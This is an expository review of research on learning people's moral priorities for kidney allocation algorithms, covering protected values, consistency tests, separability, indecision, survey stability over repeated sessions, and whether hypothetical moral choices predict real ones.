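Continuity means that no consideration is infinitely more important than another. It guarantees that the allocator in the earlier gamble could name a probability of getting 20 years that would make the gamble just as good as 10 years for certain. Suppose the worst outcome is that a rich patient buys the kidney. An allocator who prefers 10 years for certain to any gamble with even the slightest risk of a sale violates continuity.

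The last assumption, separability, means that the right choice between two patients does not depend on who gets the other kidneys. A rule that scores each patient alone needs this assumption, but a utility function that scores whole allocations, such as all the transplants in a year, does not.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people reject the idea of an exchange rate between values. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) used the term "protected values" for those that resist trade-offs with other values, especially economic ones. They proposed that protected values come from rules about actions, so people care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results.

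Suppose a hospital could sell one place on its waiting list and spend the money on ten extra transplants. A weighted sum implies that the sale becomes right at some price. Someone with a protected value would refuse at any price. Baron and Spranca expected that such a person might also think selling one place is as bad as selling ten (which they call quantity insensitivity), feel angry at the proposal, or deny that any trade-off is necessary.

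Another sign is agent relativity, the feeling that one's own involvement matters, which a sum of outcomes cannot capture. Lim and Baron, who studied protected values in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, describe how researchers measured it. For example, participants could agree that they had more of an obligation to stop their own government from allowing something than to stop another government, even if they had equal influence over both.

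The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied sacred values. According to Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, his team defined these as values that a community treats as having "infinite and transcendental significance", which rules out comparing them with ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off is a proposal to exchange a sacred value for something ordinary, such as money. Participants who read such proposals reacted with moral outrage and moral cleansing, meaning acts that reaffirm the threatened value.

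*Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* cites evidence that people who find a comparison difficult, such as one between the risks of two diseases, often still judge it consistently. People with protected values seem unwilling to make tradeoffs rather than unable to compare. For a designer, their refusal is already an answer, whereas people who find the comparison difficult need more time or better questions.

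It is less clear how firm the refusals are. The same work cites a study by Baron and Leshner that describes protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held". People express them less when the violation is small or improbable. The wording of the question also matters. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Morals do not Conquer all in Decision Making*, Daniel Bartels and Douglas Medin reproduced quantity insensitivity when they focused people on an action that does some harm before doing more good, but not every time they worded the question differently.

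People who refuse to trade off a moral value are not necessarily thinking carelessly. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* gave people environmental choices and described the same outcomes in either positive or negative terms. The wording swayed people with few protected values but had no effect on people with strong ones. Their protected values also tended to require action more than forbid it, so a list of prohibitions would not have captured them.

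A single score has trouble representing a consideration that no amount of anything else can outweigh. It can represent some other absolute views. For example, almost all of the kidney interviewees ruled out considering race, which a weight of zero expresses perfectly.

### A consistency test with wartime dilemmas

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) presents evidence on the other side. The researchers argue that the mind weighs conflicting moral values and picks the available option it judges most right. Standard dilemmas can hardly test this because they offer only two extreme choices, so the team wrote a dilemma that allows compromise.

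Country A is certain to win a war against country B. It can fight on against B's army or bomb B's civilians so that B surrenders sooner. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die if A drops no bombs, and almost none will die if A kills 4 million civilians. Between these extremes, A saves about six soldiers for every four civilians it kills. Participants chose the outcome they felt was morally right.

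The 1,745 participants, all US adults, each judged 21 such scenarios twice. The number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 million to 7 million, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. In one round, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other round, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

Guzmán and colleagues then checked the answers against the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which economists use to test whether someone's choices could come from maximising a utility function. Choosing an option reveals that the person ranks it at least as high as every other available option. Choices violate the axiom if these rankings contradict each other, even if the contradiction appears only across a chain of several choices.

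Two of the 21 scenarios illustrate a violation. In one, A can save 6 million soldiers by killing 3 million civilians, or two soldiers per civilian killed, and a participant chooses to do so. The participant could have spared 2 million civilians and saved 2 million soldiers, so they must prefer saving 6 million soldiers to sparing 2 million civilians and saving no soldiers. In the other scenario, A can save 7 million soldiers by killing 2 million civilians, or three and a half soldiers per civilian killed, but the same participant spares all the civilians. They therefore prefer sparing 2 million civilians to saving 7 million soldiers, and so also to saving 6 million, which contradicts the preference shown by their first choice.

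A person could commit up to 152 violations over 21 scenarios. Most people committed none. Their share was 71 percent when neither side was willing, 77 percent when the civilians supported the war and 78 percent when the soldiers had volunteered. The table gives the results for the version in which neither side was willing, alongside results for three kinds of simulated participant.

| Group | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
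|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who made any compromise | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: consistent except for one random slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated: each answer copied from a random participant | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |

The participants who compromised are the most informative, because anyone who always spares the civilians or always saves the soldiers passes the consistency test automatically. 71 percent of participants chose a middle option at least once, and most of them were still perfectly consistent.

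The result started a dispute with the psychologist Joshua Greene. In his dual-process theory, an emotional alarm forbids harming innocent people, while slower reasoning adds up lives. Greene had suggested that the alarm's demands are not negotiable, which would leave people jumping between extremes. He replied that the theory does not deny that people can compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that it still does not explain why the compromises are consistent. Reacting to the number of lives at stake is not enough to explain this, since the simulated participants who copied real people's answers also reacted to that number and had a median of 45 violations.

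Passing the test means that some utility function could have produced a person's answers, whether or not the person weighed anything. Someone who would never bomb civilians passes by maximising the number of civilians spared, so a person can hold a protected value and still be perfectly consistent. At least one inflexible rule can also produce consistent compromises, although Guzmán and colleagues argue that none could. A person who always split the difference, sparing half the civilians and saving half the soldiers, would pass apart from rounding errors, because the midpoint also maximises the product of the two numbers. Participants as a group did more than follow this rule, since they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

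The utility function also changed with the story. Guzmán and colleagues fitted one to the average answers, with c for civilians spared, s for soldiers saved and α for the weight on civilians. With one parameter rounded to 2, from estimates between 1.88 and 1.99, it simplifies to:

$$v = \sqrt{\alpha c} + \sqrt{(1-\alpha)\,s}$$

The weight α was 0.61 when neither side was willing, 0.49 when the civilians supported the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. In the scenario with 6 million soldiers and 4 million civilians, the formula's best option when neither side is willing spares about 2.0 million civilians and saves 2.9 million soldiers. If the soldiers volunteered, it spares 2.9 million civilians and saves 1.6 million soldiers. This shift seems reasonable because volunteers accepted a risk that conscripts did not. But weights from one version would give the wrong answer in another.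 A designer who fits weights to kidney choices should likewise expect them to shift with facts the questions leave out.

The evidence therefore supports a single scale for only one kind of situation. Both goods in the experiment were human lives, which may be easier to weigh against each other than years of life and past misconduct. Participants also judged each war separately, so the experiment could not show whether they cared about patterns across cases.

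### Several priorities in one person

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out mathematically what goes wrong when people do care about such patterns. In their model a single person holds several priorities, a condition that they call internal pluralism. (Disagreement between people is a further problem.) Each priority is a complete and transitive ranking of whole decision rules, where a rule specifies who gets the kidney in every possible case. Priority j therefore has a utility function $u_j$ over rules F, and a weight $\omega_j$ for its importance, with the weights adding up to 1:

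$$U(F) = \sum_j \omega_j\, u_j(F)$$

Flanigan and Si use U to measure how serious a learner's mistakes are. They do not claim that the person would always prefer the rule with the highest U, because some conflicts between priorities may have no resolution.

To answer a question about patients A and B, the person imagines two rules that differ only in this case, one choosing A and the other B. For each priority, the person judges which rule is better and by how much. This judgment may depend on what the rules do in all other cases, which Flanigan and Si call the background. The person combines these judgments over all possible backgrounds, for example by averaging, and then adds up the weighted evidence for A ($s_A$) and for B ($s_B$) separately.

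Keeping the totals $s_A$ and $s_B$ separate lets the model distinguish two kinds of indecision. If $s_A + s_B$ is below a threshold $\tau_r$, there is little reason to choose either patient, and the person is indifferent. If the sum is at least $\tau_r$ but $s_A$ and $s_B$ differ by less than a fraction $\tau_\kappa$ of it, the person is conflicted. With $\tau_r$ at 0.1 and $\tau_\kappa$ at 0.25, totals of 0.03 and 0.02 produce indifference, 0.30 and 0.25 produce conflict, and 0.40 and 0.05 produce a clear choice of A.

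The model reduces to an ordinary random utility model under two conditions. Every priority must be perfectly separable, meaning that the advantage of A over B is the same whatever the background. Both thresholds must also be zero, so that the person is never indifferent or conflicted. The probability of choosing A then depends only on the difference between the totals:

$$P(A) = h\big(\beta\,(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

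Here h converts differences into probabilities, and β again stands for consistency. If h is the logistic function, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Flanigan and Si prove that every random utility model that scores options individually matches some set of priorities that meets the two conditions, and that every such set matches such a model. A model and its matching priorities also have the same best rule. Anyone who fits a Bradley–Terry model to kidney choices is therefore assuming both conditions.

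### One hundred kidneys

Suppose that a region has 100 kidneys to give out, and that each time the choice is between one patient from a certain group and one from outside it. The group makes up half of the waiting list, and an allocator wants it to receive half of the kidneys. If g is the number that go to the group, this priority has the utility

$$u = -\left(\frac{g}{100} - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

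Someone now asks the allocator about one pair of patients, without saying how many of the other 99 kidneys go to the group. If that number is k, choosing the group's patient rather than the outsider changes the utility by (99 − 2k)/10,000, which is a gain of 0.0019 when k is 40 and a loss of 0.0019 when k is 59. The allocator should pick the group's patient if k is 49 or less, and the outsider if it is 50 or more.

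Every way of deciding the other 99 cases has a mirror image that supports the opposite answer just as strongly, so the reasons cancel. The allocator's answers depend only on other considerations, such as years of life, so the fitted weight for group membership is zero. An allocator who doesn't care about groups would get the same weight. If the group's patients tend to gain fewer years from a transplant, a system with these weights might give them 20 of the 100 kidneys, which only the allocator who doesn't care about groups would accept.

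More data would not help. Flanigan and Si prove that if a priority gives equal and opposite evidence across backgrounds in this way, its weight could be anything from 0 up to, but not including, 1 without detectably changing the pattern of answers. Its only effect is to shrink the differences between the other totals, which makes the person seem less consistent, and a researcher would attribute that to noise.

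Wrongly assuming separability can greatly reduce utility. In one of their examples, a rule assigns two goods to a relative and a stranger. Suppose the person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1. Giving one good to each has a utility of 0.95. A learner that assumes separability detects only the preference for family and gives both goods to the relative, for a utility of 0.10, compared with 0 for the worst possible rule.

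A priority can mislead a learner even more when its evidence does not quite cancel. If the group makes up 30 percent of the waiting list, the change in utility becomes (59 − 2k)/10,000. The average is −0.004 over all ways of deciding the other cases, in most of which the group gets about half of the kidneys. An allocator who averages in this way will lean towards the outsider in every pair. A learner would conclude from those answers that belonging to the group counts against a patient, and with no other priorities its rule would give the group none of the 100 kidneys instead of 30.

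These results assume that people treat every background alike, even unrealistic ones. A real allocator might know that the group currently gets too few kidneys and favour its patients for that reason. The answers would then contain a signal, but a Bradley–Terry model would represent it as a permanent bonus and keep favouring the group after it had received its share.

Several familiar ideas of fairness depend on what other decisions are made. Egalitarianism, in Flanigan and Si's version, means making the worst-off person as well off as possible, and who is worst off depends on the other decisions. Equal treatment requires the same decision for two patients who differ only in a trait such as race, so it applies to the pair of cases rather than to either one alone.

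### What indecision means

Even where separability holds, a survey that forces people to choose may record preferences they don't have. When Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people about which patient should get a kidney, eight explained a choice by a single prominent feature. One of them, torn between 10 years of life for a patient with a dependent and 20 years for a patient without one, said that "in a spot of indecisiveness, I went with the amount of years". Another, given the same pair, also decided on one feature but chose the patient with the dependent. Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts for signs of indecision, such as hedging, going back and forth or saying the choice was difficult, and found at least one in 18 of the 20 interviews.

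McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested what happens when people can decline to choose. They asked 15 questions about pairs of patients described by age, drinking and number of young dependents. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient, while another group of 62 could also choose to flip a coin, and did so 30 percent of the time.

When people had to choose between two patients, the more popular patient in each pair received 83 percent of the votes. In a second group, where people could flip a coin instead, the figure was 77 percent with each flip counted as half a vote for each patient, and 89 percent with flips left out. If people flipped only when the two patients seemed equally good, splitting the flips should have reproduced the forced figure. Since the forced figure lies between the other two, many of those who flipped probably leaned towards the more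 popular patient and would have chosen that patient if they had to, but preferred not to decide.

McElfresh and colleagues turned several explanations into formulas. In each, the person gives a score to choosing A, choosing B and flipping a coin, and the probability of each response is its share of the exponentials of the scores:

$$P(r) = \frac{e^{S_r}}{e^{S_A}+e^{S_B}+e^{S_{\text{coin}}}}$$

A person might flip a coin because the patients are too similar. In that case, $S_A$ is A's utility minus B's, $S_B$ is the reverse, and the coin's score is a fixed threshold. The person might instead be conflicted because each patient is better in some way. Then $S_A$ is A's advantage on the feature where A does worst. In other versions, people are indecisive when both patients seem undesirable or both seem highly desirable.

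The similarity and conflict explanations can lead to opposite predictions. In the earlier example, A would gain 10 more years of life, worth 1.0, and B has 2 more dependents, worth 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the chance of a coin flip is 45 percent if similarity causes indecision and 67 percent if conflict does. If A's advantage grows to 30 years, worth 3.0, the chance falls to 15 percent under the similarity formula but rises to 77 percent under the conflict formula, because choosing B now means giving up much more. A designer who treats every coin flip as a tie would misread people whose indecision comes from conflict.

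Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate how much forced answers worsen the rules an algorithm learns. They created 40 sets of random weights on five features and had an algorithm learn each set through queries about pairs of patients. The algorithm assumed a Bradley–Terry model, but the simulated people departed from it whenever they were indifferent or conflicted. The table shows how much utility was lost when the learned rules were used to choose among five patients, as a share of the utility gap between the best and worst choices.

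| How people settled a choice they could not decide | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Using their most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favouring the patient most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small because a rule can pick the right patient even when its weights are somewhat wrong. The weights were off by 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error, which matters to anyone who reads them as a statement of values. For instance, when people fell back on their most important feature, the weights overstated its importance.

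Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people say that they were undecided, and gave the algorithm a model that could use those answers. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2. It was 0.16 when people always chose and followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and 0.34 when the algorithm discarded the undecided answers. Undecided answers are so useful because they show that two considerations are nearly balanced. Someone who can't decide between 10 years of life and 2 dependents must value them about equally, whereas choosing the years shows only that the person values them more. Asking people to distinguish indifference from conflict made almost no further difference.

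The advantage disappeared at the highest thresholds, where the simulated people were undecided about nearly everything. They also reported their indecision honestly, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real participants might say they are undecided to avoid thinking, and a learner would then wrongly infer that they found the alternatives closely balanced.

### Repairing the scale

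A hard constraint is the simplest remedy for values that people refuse to trade. The system first removes every option that breaks the constraint, such as selling a place on the waiting list, and then scores the rest, so no benefit can outweigh a violation. But a designer must decide whether a tiny risk of a violation also counts, and people seem less absolute about small and improbable violations than a strict constraint would be. Constraints can also conflict. If the system must never pass over a child and never pass over whoever has waited longest, it has no permissible choice between a child and an adult who has waited longer.

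A lexical order always produces an answer, because it ranks the considerations instead of making them all absolute. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (George and Ozaki, 2025) defines it as comparing options on the most important feature first, and on each later feature only if they tie on all earlier ones. The paper also allows a level to combine features. For example, someone deciding whom to save from a car might first compare the number of humans and then the number of children. A group of one adult and four children would tie with a group of two adults and three children at the first level and win at the second. The kidney exchange algorithm by Freedman and colleagues was similar in that it used people's weights only to break ties.

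Lexical orders are complete and transitive, and ordinary weights can imitate them if features come in steps. Suppose three features run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and have weights of 0.9475, 0.05 and 0.0025. One step on the top feature is worth about 0.095, more than the other two can contribute together. Finer steps require more extreme weights. If features vary continuously, the lexical order violates continuity and no fixed weights can reproduce it. The moral objection is more serious, because a lexical order that puts years of life first would let one extra day outweigh five dependents. Rounding to the nearest five years would avoid this but would create an arbitrary jump at each boundary.

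Designers can also keep the objectives separate and leave the trade-off between them to whoever makes the decision. Suppose one allocation rule would add 1,500 years of life in total and give a disadvantaged group 35 of 100 kidneys, while another would add 1,400 years and give the group 48. A third, with 1,350 years and 45 kidneys, is worse than the second on both counts, so the system can discard it. The system cannot choose between the first two, so this approach suits a committee that sets policy once a year better than software that must choose a patient immediately. Because the objectives describe the whole allocation, the approach can accommodate a priority about the group's share, unlike constraints and lexical orders applied to one patient at a time.

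An "undecided" option improves the data whichever of these structures a designer chooses, but it does little to capture the concern of the allocator with 100 kidneys. That allocator may well be undecided about a pair of patients because of worry about the group's share. Someone who thinks the two patients are equally deserving may also be undecided, and the designer can't tell the two apart from their answers.

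Flanigan and Si therefore suggest asking people for their priorities directly. A system would first ask a person to describe how the rule should and should not behave. It would then ask about pairs of patients, ask for the reasons behind each answer, and add any new priorities to the list. After turning each priority into a utility function over rules, it could use those functions to interpret all the answers and estimate the weights. The person could also inspect and correct the list.

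Much can go wrong in the translation. "Save as many people as possible" could mean that a rule should save the larger group as often as it can, or that a rule fails if it ever does otherwise, and the person may not know which they meant. Flanigan and Si have not yet tried the procedure with real participants. Their theorem also limits it, because a priority whose evidence cancels does not show up in answers about single pairs, even when the person is known to hold it. To learn its weight, the system would have to ask about whole allocations, for example whether raising the group's share from 35 to 48 kidneys is worth 100 years of life. An allocator who can answer such questions consistently has a single scale for allocations rather than for patients.

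## Collecting moral judgements and measuring their stability

Designers have to fill in the scale from people's answers, whatever structure they choose for it. A survey can ask only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, and most surveys ask each one only once. When researchers showed people the same pairs of patients again days later, many gave a different answer.

### How a survey is built

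Researchers first choose which features to show participants. Keswani and colleagues surveyed more than 400 people using eight features drawn from transplant practice and earlier studies. Fitted weights can't reveal a missing feature, so researchers who choose the features in advance are assuming that their list contains everything people would use.

The next choice is which patients to describe. For most questions in that survey, a computer drew every feature of both patients independently, with all values equally likely. Heavy drinking and a short life expectancy may go together in real patients, and independent draws let a model separate their effects. But independent draws also produce unusual patients, so the method assumes that people weigh features the same way in odd combinations as in realistic ones. The method also relies heavily on the fitted model, because each participant sees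 only a tiny fraction of the possible comparisons. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) counted 5.76 million possible comparisons in a version with only five features, and each participant saw 60 in a session.

Participants then have to pick one of the two patients, even if they are undecided. Someone who is indifferent may pick A on Monday and B on Thursday without having changed any opinion.

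Attention checks are questions with an obvious answer. In one, the first patient would gain 15 years of life, while the second would gain none and was certain to reject the organ. Keswani and colleagues discarded any session in which a participant failed either of its two checks. Someone clicking at random would pass both checks in a session one time in four, and all the checks in three sessions one time in 64. The checks remove most people who never read the questions, but they can miss someone whose attention lapses halfway through.

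Both surveys also shuffled the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left. This makes repeated pairs harder to recognise, and a habit of picking the left-hand patient shows up as inconsistency rather than as a preference.

### Choosing the next question from earlier answers

Sixty questions take about 20 minutes, so researchers would like to learn as much as possible from each one. In active learning, a computer fits a model after every answer and uses it to choose the next pair. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested two ways of choosing. One picks the pair that the current model finds hardest to call. The other, a Bayesian method, keeps many candidate sets of weights w in play and picks the pair whose answer should do most to distinguish them:

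$$I = H\big(\text{average}_w\, P(A \mid w)\big) - \text{average}_w\, H\big(P(A \mid w)\big)$$

H measures the uncertainty of a two-way choice, from 0 bits when the answer is certain to 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the computer knew the weights.

Suppose two candidate models are equally likely. In the first, one dependent offsets two years of life, and in the second, one dependent offsets six. If A would gain four more years than B and B has one more dependent, the first model might give A a 95 percent chance of being chosen and the second 5 percent. The average is 50 percent, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing which model is correct would still leave 0.29 bits, so the answer is expected to provide 0.71 bits of information about which model is correct.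 If A would gain 20 more years instead, both models might give A a 95 percent chance, and the answer would provide no information about which is correct.

Active learning assumes that people's preferences stay the same during the survey, that the model has the right form, and that answers contain little noise. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who broke each assumption and compared two active methods with random questions over 5 to 50 comparisons. Both active methods did better than random questions while preferences stayed fixed. In one simulation, people switched from using all the features to using only their most important one. With five features and a switch after 10 questions, the Bayesian method was outperforming random questions again within about 10 more questions. With ten features and a switch after 20 or 30 questions, neither active method regained its lead, because both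 still used answers that no longer applied.

The advantage also shrank when the model had the wrong form, for example when the simulated people used features that the model did not include. The Bayesian method kept its advantage when noise affected only the final comparison of two scores, but mostly lost it when the weights varied from one question to the next. Active learning therefore works best for people with settled views, and a designer can't know in advance who they are. It also tends to select close calls, which are the questions people answer least consistently.

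### Ten sessions in two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues were the first to measure how stable judgements in the kidney task are. They ran two studies of up to ten sessions over two weeks and repeated six pairs of patients in every session. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and analysed the responses of the 19 and 52 people, respectively, who gave at least 300 answers.

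In each study, almost everyone agreed about three of the recurring pairs, and individuals chose the same patient in them at least 99 percent of the time. People were less consistent on the controversial pairs. In one, patient A would gain 10 years, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. They also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Patient A received 52.9 percent of all choices, but the average participant departed from their usual choice 13.6 percent of the time, so such a narrow majority could easily change on another day. Across the controversial pairs, this average ranged from 10 to 14 percent, although the range in the paper's abstract is 10 to 18 percent. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer to any recurring pair.

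The best predictor of instability was how close the two patients' scores were under the person's own fitted weights. Mistaken clicks explain little of it, since participants in the second study went back less than 2 percent of the time when a window asked them to confirm each choice. Haste is also an unlikely explanation, because people took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for the pair just described. Having many features to compare does not explain it by itself either. One pair differed on all five features and still produced 99 percent stability, because nearly all the differences favoured the same patient.

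Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person predicted the same choice. In the second study, they agreed on 79.6 percent of all possible pairs. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting error rather than from people changing their minds, because 60 answers are too few to fit a model exactly. Even for a simulated participant who always followed the same ordered rules, models of different sessions agreed only 88.6 percent of the time, about 9 points higher than for real people.

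Models of different people agreed 73.4 percent of the time, only about 6 points less than models of the same person on different days. That gap probably understates how much people differ from each other, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so contained less random error than the single-session models.

Boerstler and colleagues conclude that a single survey can be enough where stability of 80 to 90 percent is acceptable, or where the answers are likely to be clear. They do not think a policy on who gets a kidney meets either condition.

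### Response stability and model stability

The 2025 survey by Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Participants did up to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. Six pairs of patients recurred twice in every session. In two pairs, one patient was better on seven of the eight features. In another two, each patient was better on two features and they were equal on the other four. In the last two, each patient was better on four.

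For each recurring pair S and participant i, response stability is the share of answers that match the person's usual choice:

$$RS(S;i) = \frac{\text{times } i \text{ chose their more frequent answer to } S}{\text{times } i \text{ saw } S}$$

Participants departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the pair, and least often when one patient was better on nearly everything. Twenty percent is more inconsistent than it may seem. Someone who picks A eight times out of ten has a stability of 0.8, but two of those ten answers picked at random have a 36 percent chance of conflicting. A person who flipped a coin every time would have an average stability of about 0.66 over six showings and 0.62 over ten, which is above 0.5 because one patient will usually come out ahead by luck. An instability of 20 percent is therefore more than halfway from perfect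 consistency to coin-flipping.

The researchers defined a pair's difficulty for a given person as the gap between the two patients' scores with a minus sign in front, so that the hardest pairs have a difficulty of zero:

$$\text{difficulty}(A,B;i) = -\Big|\sum_F \hat\beta_F^{(i)}(A_F - B_F)\Big|$$

Here $\hat\beta_F^{(i)}$ is the person's fitted weight on feature F. Response stability was about 0.04 higher for each extra point in the gap. It was lower among people who used more features and among those who took longer to answer.

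Fixed values combined with noise could also produce these patterns, which Keswani and colleagues take as a sign that instability is not just random noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person whose weights never change still answers less consistently when two patients' scores are close, and the drift-diffusion model predicts slower answers for those pairs. Even the finding about features is ambiguous, because a model fitted to careless answers will tend to give small accidental weights to all eight features.

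Model stability gives better evidence that some people's values or methods changed. For each person, the researchers fitted one model to each session and had the models of two sessions, $j_1$ and $j_2$, predict choices for 10,000 random pairs. They then corrected the rate of agreement for chance:

$$MS(j_1,j_2;i) = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

If two models agree on 85 percent of pairs and would agree on 50 percent by chance, model stability is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70. As with the invented participant, some disagreement comes from fitting models to only 60 answers. That error should be no larger for sessions a week apart than for sessions two days apart, yet model stability fell as the interval grew. The correlation between interval and stability was weak, at −0.12, so most of the disagreement had causes other than the length of the interval.

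The researchers split participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

| Answers to recurring pairs | Fitted model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
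| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features, with large shifts in their importance |

The dividing lines are medians, so about half the participants would count as unstable on each measure no matter how consistent everyone was. The groups are useful for comparison, but their sizes do not show how common instability is.

Algorithms predicted the last group's answers less accurately than the first group's. A neural network version of the Bradley–Terry model, trained separately on each person, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the last group. The difference was 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 predicted every group less accurately than the individual models did. Some of the extra error is unavoidable, because if a person departs at random from their usual answer one time in five, no model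 can predict more than 80 percent of their answers.

For the last group, the error of the individual models also grew with the number of questions since training. The increase was statistically significant for models trained on the first, third or fourth session, and just missed significance for those trained on the second. Constant noise would make the error high but would not make it grow, so these people's judgements probably changed. They may also have become more careless as the survey went on.

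### Who dropped out

Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three valid sessions and 132 completed all five. The main results are therefore based on 29 percent of the original participants, and the fifth-session results on 9 percent.

People who return for several 22-minute sessions about kidney patients are probably more conscientious than those who leave. If so, the 6 to 20 percent range understates instability in the general public. But some people may have left because they found the decisions unusually difficult or upsetting, and they might have become more consistent with practice had they stayed. Keswani and colleagues report results only for the 404 participants who stayed. Each recurring pair appeared twice in the first session, so comparing the first-session answers of those who left and those who stayed would show whether the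 two groups differed in consistency from the start.

Dropout matters less for comparisons within the group, such as the finding that difficult pairs produced more changes than easy ones among the same people. It matters a great deal to anyone using the averages to decide how many times to question the public.

### Reflection or fatigue

Keswani and colleagues ask which preferences a system should follow when a person's preferences change. Suppose a participant gives each year of life a constant weight of 0.1, but their weight for each dependent falls from 0.4 in the first session to 0.1 in the fifth. Patient A would gain 10 more years of life than patient B, who has three more dependents. B is ahead by 1.2 to 1.0 under the first weights, and A is ahead by 1.0 to 0.3 under the last. Averaging the first and last weights also puts A ahead, by 1.0 to 0.75, so it isn't a neutral compromise.

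Whether the system should use the earlier or the later weight on dependents depends on why the weight fell. If the participant thought about dependents over several days and decided that they should matter less, the system should use the later weight. If the participant grew tired and began to look only at years of life, the earlier weight is a better guide. Either explanation could apply to the people who relied increasingly on one feature. Those who kept using many features are just as hard to interpret, since they may not have formed a settled view yet or may have been considering each case carefully.

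The right way to handle changing answers depends on why they changed. An algorithm can give recent answers more influence if the person has reflected, or discount erratic answers as noise if the person was tired. Using the wrong method would discard someone's considered view or preserve their lapses. Keswani and colleagues conclude that an individual's choices alone, even over many sessions, can't show why that person's answers changed.

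Other data could help, because reflection and fatigue should leave different traces:

| Evidence | After reflection | With fatigue or inattention |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers to a pair in one session | Usually agree, with changes between sessions | Often conflict, especially late in the session |
| Answers after a rest | The new answer remains | The old answer tends to return |
| Stated reasons | Fit the changes in other pairs too | Are missing or fit only one answer |
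| Confidence | Recovers once the person has settled on a view | Bears little relation to the changes |
| Response to new information | Changes where the information is relevant | Changes scattered across all pairs |

The last test needs a control group. Researchers could tell half the participants something relevant about dependents, such as what support their families would receive, and give the others an unrelated text of the same length. If only the first group changed its answers, and mainly in pairs where dependents differed, fatigue would be a poor explanation for the change. Researchers could also show people their conflicting answers and ask which they stand by.

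Researchers need to check the reasons people give against their choices. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them, and the ratings matched their choices least well in the two groups with the most stable answers. These people said they had used more features than their choices revealed. Reasons can also change while people are giving them, as they did for 4 of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about the kidney task. Confidence ratings would help identify people who never had a preference. Someone who switches between patients A and B and reports low confidence both times may think the two have equal claims.

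### Hypothetical and real choices

Even a perfectly stable survey answer may differ from what the person would do if a patient's life depended on it. Researchers can't test this by letting survey participants allocate real kidneys, so the evidence comes from studies of smaller harms.

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) put students in front of two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. An experimenter said that the five would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect the shock to the single mouse. No mouse got a shock. Of the 192 students who faced the mice, 16 percent did not press the button. Among 83 others who only read a description, 34 percent said they would not press it.

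All the students had also rated ten hypothetical dilemmas about harming one person to save several. Each extra point of approval on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of pressing the imaginary button by 2.14. It multiplied the odds of pressing the real button by 1.35, which was not statistically different from no effect. But students who approved more of sacrificing one person to save several felt less doubt and discomfort about their real decision.

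The study does not show that hypothetical answers predict other hypothetical answers better than they predict behaviour. The psychologists Anthony Evans and Mark Brandt objected that one significant result and one non-significant result do not establish a difference between the two. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. The estimate for the real button was too imprecise, since the published figures imply a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted the point, said that the study had been too small for that test, and called for larger replications. Plunkett and Greene (2019) agreed that hypothetical judgements can't replace the study of real decisions, but questioned the null result. When they combined two of the ratings into one, they found a borderline link with behaviour.

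Another weakness is that students were on average 55 percent sure that no shock would follow. Bostyn and colleagues reply that most felt very uncomfortable anyway, and that allowing for scepticism did not change the results.

*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two later studies in which 794 participants could let two people receive a real, painful shock or redirect it to a third person. This time, hypothetical answers moderately predicted behaviour. Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, describes the connection as only very modest.

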